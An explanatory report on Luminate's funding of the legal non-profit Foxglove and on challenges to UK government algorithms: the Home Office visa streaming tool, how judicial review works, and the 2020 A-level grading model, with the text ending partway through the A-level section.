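# Luminate's support for Foxglove and legal challenges to algorithmic decision-making

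## Luminate, Foxglove and how a legal challenge works

Foxglove is a London non-profit that uses lawsuits, investigations and public campaigns to challenge how governments and technology companies use technology. Much of its work concerns algorithmic decision-making, in which software makes decisions about people or guides the officials who make them. In 2020 it helped bring legal challenges against two British government algorithms, one that sorted visa applications and one that set A-level grades, the school-leaving results that decide most university places. The government abandoned both algorithms. Since 2022 Foxglove has also supported lawsuits in Kenya against Meta, the owner of Facebook. One of its funders is Luminate, a foundation that Pierre Omidyar, the founder of eBay, and his wife Pam established in 2018.

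According to Luminate's *Who we are*, its staff had already worked on governance and citizen engagement for more than a decade inside Omidyar Network, the couple's older philanthropic organisation. Luminate's stated mission is to give everyone, especially under-represented people, the information, rights and power to influence decisions that affect them. It funds businesses as well as non-profits. APC, an international network of groups that work on internet rights, lists data and digital rights among Luminate's four original priorities.

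Cori Crider, Martha Dark and Rosa Curling founded Foxglove in 2019. Crider had spent twelve years at Reprieve, a human-rights charity that works through the courts, according to Foxglove's *Cori Crider*. Dark had run operations at Reprieve and been chief operating officer of the Open Rights Group, a digital-rights campaign, according to Foxglove's *Martha Dark, Director*. Crider left after five years to work on competition policy, and Foxglove announced that Dark and Curling would continue as co-executive directors. One of them may now have a temporary replacement, since Foxglove advertised the post for a year in 2026 in *Co-Executive Director (parental leave cover)*.

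### How Foxglove works

The Sigrid Rausing Trust, which also funds Foxglove, describes the group's work as investigation, litigation and campaigning. Investigation matters because the facts are often secret. In the European AI & Society Fund's *Interview with Martha Dark, Foxglove*, Dark complained that governments and companies still develop many of these systems behind closed doors, without consulting the public. A lawsuit can force the disclosure of some of the facts, and a campaign gives a minister a non-legal reason to settle.

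Foxglove's 2026 campaign against Palantir, an American data-analysis company, illustrates how investigation supports its other work. Palantir supplies the Federated Data Platform, software that combines data from across the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Ministers and the company had claimed that the platform helped more than 100,000 extra patients to get operations. Foxglove obtained figures for each hospital, and its *Email your MP about Palantir's NHS contract* reports that many hospitals did fewer operations with the tool than before they adopted it. NHS England then conceded that it could not draw conclusions about cause and effect. Foxglove's figures undermined the ministers' claim, but they do not show that the software did any harm, since a hospital may do fewer operations for many reasons. By Foxglove's count, ministers repeated the claim in Parliament at least eight more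 times.

Foxglove asked its supporters to press their MPs to have the contract ended early. Instead, in November 2026, ministers kept it going until 2029 and announced a process that could end it then, Hegarty (2026) wrote for Foxglove in *Government announces FDP contract to end in 2029*.

In its 2026 job advertisement, Foxglove asks for someone who knows that court wins do not create lasting change without a public movement behind them. Martha Dark made a similar point in an article for Luminate's website, written soon after the first Kenyan lawsuit began. She said that Foxglove had yet to lose a case against the government over a discriminatory algorithm, although that record was based on very few cases. Reining in the big technology companies was harder, she said, and would take political action and a mass movement.

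### What Luminate gave

Dark's article also serves as Luminate's own confirmation that it funded Foxglove. The article is part of a series by partners in Luminate's Western Europe portfolio, which Luminate began to build in 2017. In its introduction to the series, Luminate said it would wind down its domestic work in Europe by the end of 2023, so it probably supported Foxglove at some point between 2019 and 2023. On its *Funding* page, Foxglove thanks Luminate, the Barrow Cadbury Trust, Unbound, the Open Society Foundations and the Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. Neither page gives an amount.

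Civic Tech Field Guide's *Foxglove* (2023), an entry in a directory of civic-technology projects, reports a $41,200 grant from Luminate. It gives no date or purpose for the grant and cites no supporting document. Neither Luminate's article nor Foxglove's list confirms the figure, which could be all of Luminate's support or one of several payments.

It is just as uncertain whether Luminate gave Foxglove a core grant, which an organisation may spend on any of its work, or a project grant, which is tied to one purpose. One Luminate list includes core funding for SERAP, a Nigerian group, to support strategic litigation, meaning lawsuits chosen to change a rule or practice as well as to help the claimant. The same list includes an 18-month project grant to Systemic Justice for research on how technology harms marginalised communities in Europe. An older list includes general funding for GFF, a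 German civil-rights organisation, to build a lasting structure for strategic litigation. A core grant to Foxglove would be consistent with the funding for SERAP and GFF, but those grants are weak evidence that Foxglove received one. Dark's article ends with a request for "further core funding", which suggests that somebody had already given some, but she addressed it to funders in general. None of these sources connects Luminate's money with the visa case, the grading case or the Kenyan lawsuits.

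Some Luminate money may also have reached Foxglove through a pooled fund, which several foundations pay into. Luminate lists a grant to establish such a fund for European civil-society groups that work on AI, and the description fits the European AI Fund, since renamed the European AI & Society Fund. In 2021 that fund gave Foxglove €90,000, from a €1.55 million round for sixteen organisations, to bring legal cases and tell the public about them, according to its *Announcing our open call grantees*.

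Other funders have published more. The Digital Freedom Fund pays for digital-rights lawsuits in Europe. Its *UK Home Office visa application streaming algorithm* describes an emergency grant to file the claim in the visa case and a second grant for the rest of the litigation. The largest sums come from the Ford Foundation, an American philanthropy, for Foxglove's work on the rights of technology workers. They appear in the foundation's *Core support for the Tech Worker Justice Lab* and in a later record that adds money for a fellowship. The Sigrid Rausing Trust's profile of Foxglove gives no sum.

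| Funder | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luminate, according to Civic Tech Field Guide | $41,200 | not stated | not stated |
| Digital Freedom Fund | €35,702 | not stated | the visa case |
| European AI & Society Fund | €90,000 | April 2021 to April 2022 | legal cases and public communication on AI |
| Ford Foundation | $400,000 | January 2023 to December 2024 | core support for the Tech Worker Justice Lab |
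| Ford Foundation | $460,000 | January 2025 to December 2026 | core support for the same lab, and a fellowship |

If the directory is right about Luminate, Ford has committed about twenty times as much.

### What a funder can take credit for

The Digital Freedom Fund awarded its grant for a particular lawsuit, so it can say that it paid for part of that case. But it cannot say that the lawsuit would have failed without the money, because Foxglove and its partner, the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), might have found the €35,702 elsewhere.

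A core funder has a less direct claim to credit. Its money pays for salaries, rent and the months of inquiry before anyone knows whether there is a case, so it can fairly say it helped keep the organisation going. It cannot claim the victories as its own, because the same money also paid for unsuccessful investigations. Ford's support falls somewhere between, since the money is core but restricted to one programme. It is relevant to the Kenyan work (the first grant names Africa as the place that benefits) but hardly at all to the algorithm cases of 2020, which came before it.

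The claim weakens further with each intermediary. Ford gave the Digital Freedom Fund $130,000 of general support between March 2020 and February 2022, according to the Ford Foundation's *General support for advancing strategic litigation on digital rights in Europe*. Some of that money may have gone to the visa case, but nobody could show how much. The same is true of any Luminate money that passed through the European pooled fund. On the available evidence, Luminate can say only that it supported Foxglove.

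### Should foundations pay for lawsuits?

The argument for foundation funding is that few people would rationally bring such a case with their own money, however strong it was. In England the losing side normally pays the winner's legal costs as well as its own, so a person who sues a government department risks far more than a visa fee or an exam grade is worth to them, while most of the benefit of winning goes to thousands of strangers. A foundation can take on that risk for them. It can also pursue aims beyond the individual claim. The Digital Freedom Fund's stated goal in the visa case, for example, was to encourage regulation of all data-driven decision-making by the British government.

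English law restricted this arrangement for centuries. Until Parliament abolished the offence in 1967, it was a crime for an outsider with no proper interest in a lawsuit to pay for it. One objection that remains is that lawyers may put their funders' aims ahead of their clients'. Derrick Bell, an American civil-rights lawyer, argued in *Serving Two Masters* (1976) that lawyers in the school desegregation cases had kept pressing for racial balance, which their organisation's supporters and donors favoured, when many of the black parents they represented cared more about better schools. A second objection is that donors are unelected, and any rich person with a grievance can use the same method. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of Palantir, secretly paid for the lawsuit that bankrupted the news company Gawker in 2016. A foundation can also withdraw its support in the middle of a case. Luminate announced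 its withdrawal from domestic work in Europe in the same article in which Dark described several new lawsuits in preparation.

These objections are stronger against some grants than others. Bell's worry applies most to a funder that pays for a single case, because it chooses which wrong gets to court. A core funder leaves that choice to the lawyers and their clients, but has much less to show for its money. Long core grants would also partly address the problem of sudden withdrawal. They do nothing about the donor's lack of a mandate. The obvious partial remedy for that is to publish the amounts, dates and conditions of grants, and this information is missing for Luminate's support for Foxglove.

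Luminate itself is still active in the field. Luminate's *The context* describes an affiliate, Luminate Strategic Initiatives, that operates mainly in Europe, counts litigation among its four areas of activity and employs a litigation director. Luminate committed $500,000 to AI governance work by Data Privacy Brazil in about 2024. At around the same time, it gave $1 million for work on AI in Europe, which the European AI & Society Fund announced in *Luminate provides $1 million to grow our work*. The fund's more recent *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* quotes a different Omidyar body, the AI Collaborative, as a supporter and does not mention Luminate. So the Omidyar family's money was still going into European AI policy in 2025–26, though perhaps increasingly through bodies other than Luminate.

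### Accountability and judicial review

Foxglove's *Who We Are* explains that the organisation goes to court because existing justice systems, for all their flaws, "can still hold power to account", though it adds that this approach does not suit every problem. Accountability, in a sense close to the political scientist Mark Bovens's, is a duty to disclose and justify one's conduct to a body that can impose consequences. A government can satisfy one part of this definition without the others. It might publish a description of an algorithm without defending the choice to use it. A minister might defend the algorithm in Parliament but keep its workings secret. Or a department might scrap it, which is a real consequence, without explaining what was wrong.

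When the body being challenged is a public body in England and Wales, the main legal route to all three is judicial review, in which a court examines whether the body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was a good one. The procedure covers bodies that exercise public functions, so the Kenyan lawsuits against a private company had to use a different procedure.

A legal challenge begins with a formal pre-action letter. In it, the claimant identifies the decision, explains why they think it is unlawful, asks for relevant information and states what the public body should do to avoid a lawsuit. The body normally has 14 days to reply. It can defend the decision, explain it more fully or concede, and its reply is sometimes the first official account of how a system works. Even if the correspondence is continuing, the claimant must file the claim promptly and at most three months after the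 grounds for it arose.

If the reply does not settle the matter, the claimant files the claim and asks for permission to proceed. A judge reads the papers from both sides and decides whether the claim is arguable. The claimant must also have a "sufficient interest" in the decision, which courts interpret broadly enough to include organisations as well as the people directly affected. Foxglove worked with an organisation, JCWI, in the visa case and with a student, Curtis Parfitt-Ford, in the grading case.

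A public body facing judicial review has a duty of candour, which requires it to give the court a full and accurate account of how it reached its decision, including the facts that hurt its case. This differs from disclosure in an ordinary civil lawsuit, in which each side must usually hand over its relevant documents. When the decision came from software, the public body must explain the software. A department that has refused to do so for years may find this the most uncomfortable stage.

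At the hearing, the judge works mainly from written evidence and legal argument. The judge decides whether the body had the power to do what it did, followed a fair procedure, considered what the law required it to consider, and complied with equality and data protection law. An algorithm's accuracy does not determine whether it is lawful. If the claimant wins, the judge can quash the decision, forbid the body to act on it, order the body to perform a duty, or declare what the law is. These remedies are discretionary, and a body that loses on procedure can often make the same decision again by following the correct procedure.

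The government can concede at any point before judgment. It might concede after the first letter, when it has spent little, or after permission, when a judge has found the claim arguable and complying with the duty of candour is about to become expensive. The claimant gets a result sooner and without the risk of losing. But courts rarely rule on disputes that no longer have practical effect, so a concession usually means that no judge decides whether the algorithm was lawful. Other departments with similar software then have no precedent to follow.

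The Home Office conceded in this way in August 2020, after JCWI and Foxglove filed their claim but before the hearing. The Digital Freedom Fund lists the case as won, and Foxglove's *Our impact and success* calls it the "first successful judicial review" of an algorithmic decision-making system in British government. That is a fair description of the result, but the court gave no judgment. Foxglove then had to rely on persuasion when it pressed the Home Office for a fair and transparent replacement.

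## The Home Office visa tool and discrimination by risk score

The streaming tool was Home Office software that rated visa applications red, amber or green according to the risk that the applicant would break immigration rules. The Home Office introduced it in 2015 and stopped using it in August 2020, after JCWI and Foxglove brought their legal challenge. Officials still decided every application, but the two sides disputed how much the rating influenced them and whether it could lawfully depend on the applicant's nationality.

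### How the tool worked

*An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), a report by the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, describes the tool in detail. An applicant completed an online form, and staff at a decision-making centre entered it into the system. The tool then worked through a series of yes/no questions to reach a rating. Green meant low risk, amber meant medium risk or evenly balanced evidence, and red meant a greater likelihood of refusal. The Home Office regularly updated the tool with data on immigration abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions by earlier visitors. Staff in Croydon recalled that temporarily deleting one question had turned some green cases amber.

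According to UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020), the Home Office kept a list of "suspect" nationalities, and anyone who held one automatically received a red rating. For everyone else, nationality could still combine with other factors to produce an amber or red rating. The Home Office could add a nationality to the list because it associated that nationality with many "adverse events", which included overstaying and unauthorised work, but also refused visa applications.

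The colour determined how much time managers expected an official to spend on a case. Bolt's figures for visit visas at the Croydon centre show the daily targets and the results for January and February 2017:

| Rating | Applications | Target decisions per official per day | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 75 | 3.6% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 35 | 18.9% |
| Red | 6,421 | 25 | 51.4% |

An official therefore had about three times as long for a red application as for a green one. Officials used the extra time for checks such as verifying documents, telephoning employers and interviewing sponsors in Britain, so red applicants waited longer. Agreeing with the colour was also less trouble than departing from it, because managers reviewed the refusal of a green application or the approval of a red one but had no duty to review the approval of a green one.

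Red applicants were about fourteen times as likely as green applicants to be refused a visa. That does not prove that the colour caused the refusals, because a tool that was good at spotting weak applications would produce the same pattern. Officials also approved nearly half of the red applications. Among applications to settle in Britain, Croydon approved 72% of those rated red and 62.5% of those rated amber in the same two months.

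Individual files gave better evidence that the rating influenced decisions. When inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to defend them by pointing to the rating. Bolt warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and saw a risk that the software would become a "de facto decision-making tool". In summarising Foxglove's argument, UK Human Rights Blog wrongly reports that he found this had already happened.

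### The feedback loop

JCWI and Foxglove argued that the tool could keep a nationality on the suspect list even if its applicants were no riskier than anyone else. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 people from country A and 1,000 from country B apply each year, and that 100 in each group would overstay. Last year, by chance, officials recorded slightly more adverse events for A, so they put A on the list, check its applicants closely and give B's a quick look.

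| Invented example, one year | Country A (red) | Country B (green) |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would overstay if admitted | 100 | 100 |
| Would-be overstayers refused | 80 | 30 |
| Genuine visitors refused | 40 | 0 |
| Total refusals | 120 | 30 |

If refusals determine next year's score, A now looks four times as risky as B, although their true risk is the same. A stays on the list, officials check its applicants closely again, and the figures are the same the following year. If the Home Office also made its checks stricter as the score rose, the gap would widen.

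But the Home Office counted overstaying as well as refusals, which weakened the loop. In the example, 20 overstayers from A and 70 from B got into the country. If the Home Office detected all of them, the totals would be 140 adverse events for A and 100 for B. The gap of 40 would consist entirely of genuine visitors whom officials wrongly refused. Without those mistakes, the two countries would have equal scores and the loop would disappear. The loop's strength therefore depended on how many breaches the Home Office missed after people arrived, and on how often stricter checks led officials to refuse genuine visitors. The claimants had found a flaw in the design, but they could not measure its effect without the Home Office's data and weightings.

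### JCWI's claim and the Home Office's answers

After press reports about the tool in 2019, JCWI and Foxglove spent months trying to find out how it worked. Their pre-action correspondence with the Home Office began that October, according to Foxglove's *papers filed for judicial review of the Home Office’s visa algorithm*. In one reply the Home Office confirmed that nationality was "one of the relevant factors". It never disclosed how much weight each factor carried. JCWI filed its claim in June 2020, with a grant from the Digital Freedom Fund towards the costs.

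The claim was based on the Equality Act 2010, which includes nationality in its definition of race. The Home Office would have struggled to dispute this, because it relied on a special ministerial permission to treat nationalities differently.

JCWI then argued that the tool treated people worse because of their nationality. Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020) explains that this is direct discrimination under section 13 of the Act, and that section 29 forbids it in public services and functions. According to the Digital Freedom Fund, the Home Office's position was that the software only sorted applications and that human caseworkers made the final decision. That is a weak answer to this part of the claim, because applicants who wait longer and whose applications are viewed with more suspicion are treated worse even if they get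 the visa.

The Home Office had a much stronger argument under the exception for immigration functions. A public body normally cannot justify direct race discrimination, but Schedule 3 of the Act lets a minister authorise discrimination by nationality in immigration work. A minister had authorised "more rigorous examination" of applications from listed nationalities, and the Home Office's view was that a red rating was simply a way to organise that examination.

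JCWI replied that the rating went beyond what the minister had authorised, because it influenced the result as well as the amount of scrutiny. The case probably depended on how officials used the rating. The authorisation covered much of what they did if they took red as an instruction to look harder, but not if they took it as evidence against the applicant. A Home Office manager later told inspectors that under the old system "red was refuse and green was issue". This supports JCWI, though officials approved nearly half of Croydon's red applications, which suggests that the manager was exaggerating.

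The claim also alleged irrationality, a ground that did not depend on the Equality Act. A court can find a public body's decision irrational if no reasonable body could have made it, or if the reasoning behind it was seriously flawed. JCWI argued that the feedback loop was such a flaw, because the Home Office treated refusals that its own ratings had encouraged as proof that the ratings were right. The Home Office could have answered that an official had considered each refused case individually, so refusals were some evidence of risk. Irrationality is hard to prove in court, and the claimants had no figures for the size of the loop's effect. Foxglove also alleged that the Home Office had not carried out the legally required data protection impact assessment.

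When JCWI filed the claim, the Home Office said the tool "complies fully" with the law, according to Computer Weekly's *Immigrants’ rights campaigners take Home Office to court over visa algorithm*. The department never had to defend that position at a hearing.

### A concession without a precedent

On 3 August 2020 the government's lawyers wrote to Foxglove that the Home Office would stop using the tool from 7 August, "pending a redesign of the process". *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* (Trendall, 2020) quotes the letter. The lawyers said the home secretary, Priti Patel, would consider the points about nationality and unconscious bias with an open mind but did not accept the allegations. They added that the pandemic had reduced the number of applications, which made it a good time for a redesign, and invited JCWI to withdraw its claim. In the meantime, officials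 would sort applications by personal attributes such as previous travel, and "nationality will not be taken into account". According to Statewatch's *Threat of legal challenge forces Home Office to abandon "racist visa algorithm"*, the Home Office also promised to carry out equality and data protection impact assessments and to finish the redesign by 30 October 2020.

In EIN's *Home Office suspends use of digital streaming tool for visa applications*, Chai Patel, JCWI's legal policy director, called this "the UK's first successful court challenge to an algorithmic decision system" and said that the decision "effectively concedes the claim". He was right about the practical result, since JCWI had asked for an order to halt the tool until a review and the Home Office halted it. But JCWI had also asked the court to declare the tool unlawful, and it got neither a declaration nor an admission.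 Monckton Chambers' phrase, "successful legal challenge", is therefore more accurate than "successful court challenge". The lawsuit also may not have been the only reason the Home Office dropped the tool. Senior managers later acknowledged that it had made them reconsider their approach, but they also said that the pandemic had given them a convenient moment to replace the tool.

A court did set a precedent on automated systems that same month, in a case that Foxglove did not bring. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident supported by the campaign group Liberty, had challenged South Wales Police's use of cameras that compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. On 11 August 2020, in R (Bridges) v South Wales Police, the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. The rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras, and the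 force's data protection impact assessment was inadequate. The force had also breached the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act, which requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect equality, including the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination.

The judges found that the police had never done enough to check whether the facial recognition software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities. They did not find that the software was biased. The supplier had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons, but the judges held that this did not relieve the police of their duty. The police also argued that an officer always looked at a match before acting on it, and the judges held that this was not enough. Proving that a system discriminates is very difficult for an outsider, and the ruling means that a claimant can win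 under the equality duty without doing so.

Bridges would have helped JCWI answer the argument that humans made the final decision, at least under the equality duty, but it would not have settled the visa case. The Equality Act exempts immigration functions from part of that duty, so the Home Office need not consider how to advance equality of opportunity between nationalities. The duty also concerns how a public body makes its decision, so a body that carries out a proper assessment may keep its system. South Wales Police later resumed using facial recognition.

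The Public Law Project, a legal charity, has since used the equality duty against another Home Office tool, which selects couples for investigation as possible sham marriages. Its pre-action letter argued that the courts had made the duty more demanding for new digital systems, Local Government Lawyer reported.

### What replaced the tool

The interim system had no colours. Neal (2023), in *An inspection of visit visa operations*, describes how staff checked each application by hand for four attributes:

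- travel to Britain or Ireland, or residence in much of Europe, in the previous five years
- a trip that would cost no more than 10% of the applicant's annual income
- two years of employment, for the applicant or the person paying
- a planned stay of less than a month

Applications with at least three of these were "non-complex" and went to junior officials. The rest were "complex" and went to more senior ones.

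The Home Office resumed using nationality to sort visa applications on 30 October 2021, a year after the deadline for the redesign. A new ministerial authorisation allowed extra scrutiny of listed nationalities, and in November the Home Office partly automated the sorting. *Immigration AI in 2025* (Kapadia, 2025) says that the Home Office had promised in 2020 not to use nationality in replacement systems, but the promise in the August letter covered only the redesign period. Because the visa case produced no judgment, JCWI had no ruling from it to use against the new authorisation.

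The current system is the Complexity Application Routing Solution, or CARS. The Home Office's staff guidance, *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V))* (2023), describes three steps for visitor applications. The software first compares the application with a set of risk profiles and with telephone numbers and email addresses from past frauds, and classes it as complex if anything matches. A profile can include a nationality only if it is on the minister's list. One example in the guidance is a profile of first-time travellers of a listed nationality who work for an employer whose staff have submitted forged bank statements.

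If nothing matches, the software checks for a single strong indicator, such as a record of lawful visits to Britain or a declared criminal offence. If it finds none, it checks for at least three of nine weaker positive attributes, one of which must be easy to verify. Junior officials can approve non-complex applications but cannot refuse them, so they pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. Under the guidance, all officials are not to base their decisions on the routing, and staff are to enter the reason for the routing code in the case system as "outcome of streaming tool".

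Neal inspected an earlier version in the winter of 2022–23 and found that it distinguished between applicants more finely than the old list. Of the 42 profiles in use, 41 sent applications to the complex queue. They covered 21 nationalities, and none of the 41 relied on nationality alone. Some were still very broad. The Home Office justified one by noting that about 6% of the people who matched it had claimed asylum after receiving a visa. The routing also affected waiting times. Of the applications received on 1 November 2022, officials decided 92% of the non-complex ones within 15 working days but only 50% of the complex ones, although both groups paid the same fee.

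Neal found less evidence that the routing affected results. In 81 of 100 sampled cases, inspectors were completely satisfied that it had not affected the result. In the other 19, the official's notes mentioned the routing, but staff said this was standard wording. Practice did not always follow the policy. One centre referred every first-time traveller from Africa to a senior caseworker, and inspectors could not establish a legal basis for this. Neal concluded that, on balance, the Home Office was meeting its equality duty, although five of the ten equality assessments inspectors sampled cited Wikipedia for statistics.

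A weaker form of the feedback loop may also have survived. The minister's list depends partly on asylum claims, which people make after they arrive, and partly on refusals under the immigration rules on false documents and deception, a much narrower category than all refusals. But officials who check some nationalities more closely will find more of their forgeries, even if forgery is equally common among other nationalities.

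The Home Office extended this kind of routing to student visas in 2023, and to marriage and family visas and refugee family reunion in April 2025. It describes CARS(V) as basic algorithms, not machine learning, and Malhotra (2024), in *Visas*, told Parliament as a minister that neither CARS(V) nor the streaming tool used AI. Ministers can also restrict visas by nationality without using a risk score. According to Faegre Drinker's *5 March 2026 Statement of Changes* (2026), the Home Office has refused student visa applications from nationals of Afghanistan, Cameroon, Myanmar and Sudan under the Immigration Rules since 26 March 2026.

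### What the transparency records disclose

Since 2024 the government has required its central departments to publish records of their algorithmic tools, subject to exemptions. The requirement covers tools with "a significant influence" on decisions that affect the public, according to *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS*. A record normally explains a tool's purpose, the data it uses, who is responsible for it and how people oversee it. In May 2025, Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* reported 26 new records from central government and ten from devolved and local bodies over the previous few months.

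The Home Office has published a record for CARS(V). Its summary, which the law firm Burges Salmon reproduces, describes a "semi-automated workflow routing solution" that identifies likely complexity from "declared attributes". JCWI and Foxglove had to write letters for months to learn that much about the streaming tool. Unlike the summary, the staff guidance mentions nationality, but the Home Office has removed the passages that list the single attributes it treats as strong signs of a complex or a simple case. Applicants therefore cannot find out which of their answers would put them in the slower queue.

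## The 2020 A-level algorithm and judging a person by a group

The visa tool rated people partly by what others of their nationality had done. On 13 August 2020, six days after the Home Office stopped using it, students in England received A-level grades that depended heavily on what earlier students at their school had done. After the government cancelled that summer's exams, Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had designed a statistical model to produce grades. The model lowered 39.1% of the grades teachers had proposed. With Foxglove's support, Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old at a comprehensive school in west London, threatened Ofqual with a judicial review. On 17 August the government let students have their teachers' grades instead.

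### Why Ofqual needed a model

The government decided on 18 March 2020 to close schools to most pupils and cancel the summer exams. Oldroyd (2025), in *Corporate statement of Jenny Oldroyd on behalf of the Department for Education*, told the Covid inquiry that neither the department nor Ofqual had a plan for losing a whole exam series. Officials had considered postponing the exams to September but feared that months of home learning would put disadvantaged students further behind.

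On 31 March the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, sent Ofqual a formal direction asking for results based on schools' judgements of their students' ability, supplemented by other evidence. He also wanted the distribution of grades to resemble that of previous years, as far as possible. Ofqual is independent of ministers, but it must by law have regard to such directions. The two requests would conflict if teachers' estimates were generous. According to FE Week's *Ofqual and the exams fiasco*, Ofqual's first advice to ministers was that moderating those estimates fairly for every student would be "challenging if not impossible".

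For each subject, schools submitted the grade they thought each student would most likely have achieved, and ranked the students from best to worst. The grades were generous. If Ofqual had accepted them, the share at A or above would have risen from 25.2% in 2019 to 37.7% in 2020, whereas it had changed by about one percentage point between 2018 and 2019. Some schools were much more generous than others. Oldroyd quotes an analysis that found some schools with a normal spread of past results, from A* to E, had proposed nothing below an A.

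### How the standardisation model worked

Ofqual published the full method on results day in a technical report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). In large classes the standardisation model ignored the teachers' grades and used only their ranking. It first predicted how many of each grade the school should get in a subject, using this formula:

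$$P_{kj} = c_{kj} + r_j\,(q_{kj} - p_{kj})$$

- $P_{kj}$ is the predicted share of this year's students at school $j$ who get grade $k$ or better.
- $c_{kj}$ is the share of the school's students who got grade $k$ or better in the previous three years.
- $p_{kj}$ is the share of those earlier students who would have done so if they had made typical national progress since their GCSEs, the exams taken at 16.
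- $q_{kj}$ is the same estimate for this year's students.
- $r_j$ is the proportion of students with GCSE results on record, either in the earlier years or in this one, whichever is lower.

The model therefore started from the school's past results and raised or lowered them if the 2020 class had better or worse GCSEs than its predecessors. In Ofqual's own illustration, 42.7% of a school's past students had got a B or better. The 2020 class had somewhat stronger GCSEs, which raised the prediction to 47.5%, or 17 of its 35 students. The 17 students whom teachers had ranked highest then got at least a B. Finally, exam boards adjusted the grade boundaries nationally to bring each subject's overall results close to a national prediction, which could change the grades of students near a boundary.

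An invented school shows what this meant for an exceptional student. Suppose nobody there has got an A* in the subject for three years, so $c$ is zero. This year's class has 25 students, all with GCSE results on record, so $r$ is 1. To estimate $p$ and $q$, Ofqual divided students nationally into ten equal groups by their average GCSE result. In the example table in its report, 36.1% of the top group got an A*, compared with 0.5% of the fifth group. Suppose all the school's earlier students and 24 of this year's are in the fifth group, but this year's best student is in the top group.

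| Step | A* grades |
|---|---|
| Past results, $c$ | 0% |
| Estimate for earlier students, $p$ | 0.5% |
| Estimate for this year, $q$ = (24 × 0.5% + 36.1%) ÷ 25 | 1.92% |
| Prediction, $P$ = 0 + 1 × (1.92% − 0.5%) | 1.42% |
| Number of students, 25 × 1.42% | 0.36 |

The model gave the first-ranked student an A* only if the predicted number of A*s in the class was at least 0.5. Here it is 0.36, so the student gets an A at best, whatever grade the teachers proposed. A larger class would not help, because the student adds the same fraction to the total whatever the class size. A second student from the top group would raise the total to 0.71, and the model would then give one A* to whichever of the two the teachers had ranked first.

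Foxglove warned before results day that a student on course for a school's first A would almost certainly not get it. The figures in Ofqual's table support that warning for a student in the second GCSE group, who would add only 0.38 of an A, but not for a student in the top group, who would add 0.72 and so receive an A.

To reassure people, Ofqual stressed that a student's own GCSE results did not dictate the student's grade. But this meant that the best individual evidence available, apart from the teachers' ranking, counted only as a small part of a class average. Officials knew about the problem. *Exam results 2020* (MacNamara, 2020), a Cabinet Office note written after the reversal, records that on 31 July the exam body Cambridge Assessment warned that the model would disadvantage between 400 and 4,000 high-performing students, and suggested giving their names to universities. The government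 and Ofqual decided to deal with the problem through appeals.

### Who gained and who lost

Of 718,276 A-level grades, the model lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three or more. It raised 2.2% and left the rest unchanged.

Very small classes kept their teachers' grades, because a few past results don't reliably predict how the next few students will do. The rule is usually described as "five or fewer", which is a simplification. Ofqual took the harmonic mean of the number of 2020 entries and the number of past entries in the data. This type of average gives more weight to the smaller number. If the mean was below 5, the teachers' grades stood, and if it was above 15, they had no weight. In between, the model combined them with its statistical grades, weighting the two equally at 10. A school that had never taught the subject before kept its teachers' grades whatever the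 class size.

Since teachers' grades were generous, students in small classes gained. Small classes were common in subjects such as Latin, German and music, and in independent schools. The technical report gives the percentage of grades at A or above for each type of school:

| School or college | 2019 | 2020 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 |
| Comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 |
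| Academy | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 |
| Selective state school | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form, further education and tertiary colleges | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 |

The 4.7-point rise at independent schools caused much of the anger. But comprehensives gained almost as much relative to where they started, with top grades rising by about a tenth at both kinds of school. The colleges, with their large classes, gained almost nothing.

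Ofqual could have offset the more generous grades in small classes by marking large classes down further. It refused because students in large classes would then have received lower grades than the model calculated for them. Those students were still at a disadvantage, because they were competing with students from small classes for the same university places.

### Parfitt-Ford's claim and Ofqual's answers

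Parfitt-Ford did well under the model and was pleased with his results, according to Foxglove's *We put a stop to the A Level grading algorithm!* He objected to what it would do to others. His lawyers first wrote to Ofqual on 12 August, the day before results. They wanted a new appeal route and more weight for teachers' grades, according to Foxglove's press release, reproduced in Statewatch's *UK* (2020). The formal pre-action letter followed on 14 August. His barristers summarised it in Cornerstone Barristers' *Legal action threatened over model ‘standardising’ A-level Grades* (2020).

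Their best argument was probably that Ofqual had departed from its statutory purpose. Under the Apprenticeships, Skills, Children and Learning Act 2009, Ofqual must aim to ensure that qualifications "give a reliable indication of knowledge, skills and understanding". If a student could not get an A* because nobody at the school had recently got one, the grade was poor evidence of what that student knew. But Ofqual must also aim to promote public confidence and keep standards consistent over time, and an A would have been much easier to get in 2020 than in 2019 if teachers' grades had stood. Ofqual (2025) acknowledged to the Covid inquiry that these aims sometimes "pull in different directions".

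A judge might have accepted the model as a reasonable compromise in an emergency. The appeals process was harder to defend, because students could appeal over wrong data or a faulty procedure but not on the ground that the grade did not reflect their own ability.

The lawyers also called it irrational to rely on a school's history in large classes and on teachers in small ones. They gave the example of a student predicted As in maths and further maths, who might get a B in maths, a popular subject, but keep the A in further maths. In 2020, 3.1% of students who took both subjects got a higher grade in further maths, up from 0.2% in 2019. But Ofqual had a sound statistical reason for treating small classes differently, which would have made irrationality difficult to prove.

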